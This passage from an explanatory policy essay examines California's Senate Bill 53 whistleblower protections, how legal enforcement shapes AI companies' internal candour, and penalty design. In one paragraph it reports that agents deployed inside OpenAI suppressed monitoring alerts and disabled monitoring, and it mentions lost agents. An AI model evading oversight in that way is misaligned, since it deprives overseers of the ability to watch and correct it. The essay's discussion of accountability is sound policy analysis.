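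The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a tester tells the attorney general that her company skipped a promised evaluation, and the company dismisses her a month later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Employers can usually find some fault with anyone's work, so without this rule a pretext might be enough to defeat her claim.

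She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. These protections address a problem in the inspectors general's case, where a court found their dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

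The main limitation is who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The amendments removed contractors, who may do much of the model testing. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed that a test never ran would also lack the new law's full protection.

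"Illusion" is too strong, however, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations of Senate Bill 53. They lack protection mainly when they report a danger that breaks no rule. Contractors are in a weaker position, which the legislature could fix by restoring them to the definition.

Employees also need to know which document the company has broken. A late Risk Report would break Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the new law would protect an employee who told the attorney general about it only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the delay also violated that law or revealed a serious danger. Few safety researchers could judge this confidently without a lawyer. Developers could remove the uncertainty by protecting anyone who reports a suspected breach of either document to a public authority. The new law would still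 not protect reports to journalists or to an evaluator such as METR, because they are not on its list of recipients.

California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS reports. No court has ruled on the allegation. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times, so current and former employees may influence the case.

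### How outside enforcement affects repair inside

The threat of a lawsuit can make an internal enforcer's warnings harder to ignore. When a Responsible Scaling Officer tells an executive that skipping a test would break company policy, the executive may treat it as an internal matter. If the test is also in the framework that California enforces, the officer can add that skipping it would be illegal and that any of several employees could report it, so replacing the officer wouldn't remove the risk.

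Outside enforcement is too slow to fix safety failures directly. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and California sued nearly four months later. That is quick by legal standards, but a developer can release several models in that time. By then OpenAI had already strengthened some safeguards and called for tougher rules, so the lawsuit cannot have caused those changes. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, as may embarrassment, customer pressure and a sincere wish to prevent another attack.

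The threat can also make companies less willing to write down what went wrong. Under Senate Bill 53, a clear internal notice of breach could be the state's best evidence of a violation, and the company has no right to avoid the penalty by fixing the problem. A lawyer might advise the officer to write that the team had "identified an opportunity to improve testing", which would not tell readers whether a breach had occurred or when the company had to repair it. A company might also give the investigation to its lawyers to keep it confidential, and the engineers who needed to learn from it might never see the result.

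OpenAI's experience gives other developers some reason to worry that their disclosures will be used against them. California drew on the company's own disclosures, including its count of lost agents. Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer that never looked for such behaviour would have had less to disclose. But the state also criticises OpenAI for withholding details, so disclosing less did not protect the company either.

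Larger fines discourage candour more, so a fine large enough to deter a breach can also discourage people from documenting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clear internal notice raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 50%. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the notice costs the company at most $400,000 on average, which is little compared with the value of finding and fixing a serious problem. With the possible European fine of €600 million, the average cost could be up to €240 million.

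The law puts some limits on evasive record-keeping. The monthly and quarterly updates it requires for the anonymous channel create records inside the company. A developer that redacts a document it is legally required to publish must keep the full text for five years. A company that knows about a breach and tells the public it has complied risks a separate penalty. The good-faith defence could give executives a reason not to ask whether the company has complied, but a court might find it unreasonable to vouch for compliance without checking.

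Legislators could encourage honesty without excusing a first violation by reducing the fine when a developer promptly reports its own violation and repairs it by a fixed date. The attorney general would still be free to seek an order protecting the public. Legislators could also set a higher penalty for hiding a violation than for the violation itself. This approach would follow the logic of aviation's reporting rules. Until the legislature acts, the attorney general could publish a policy on how much credit the office gives for early disclosure.

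Nobody has yet measured whether AI companies keep fewer candid records because of these laws. Some relevant figures should appear from January 1, 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from protected employees. Low numbers would be hard to interpret, because they could mean that companies were behaving well, that the definitions were too narrow, or that people were afraid to report. A year with many employee reports but few company reports would be more informative, because it would suggest that developers were not disclosing what their own staff could see.
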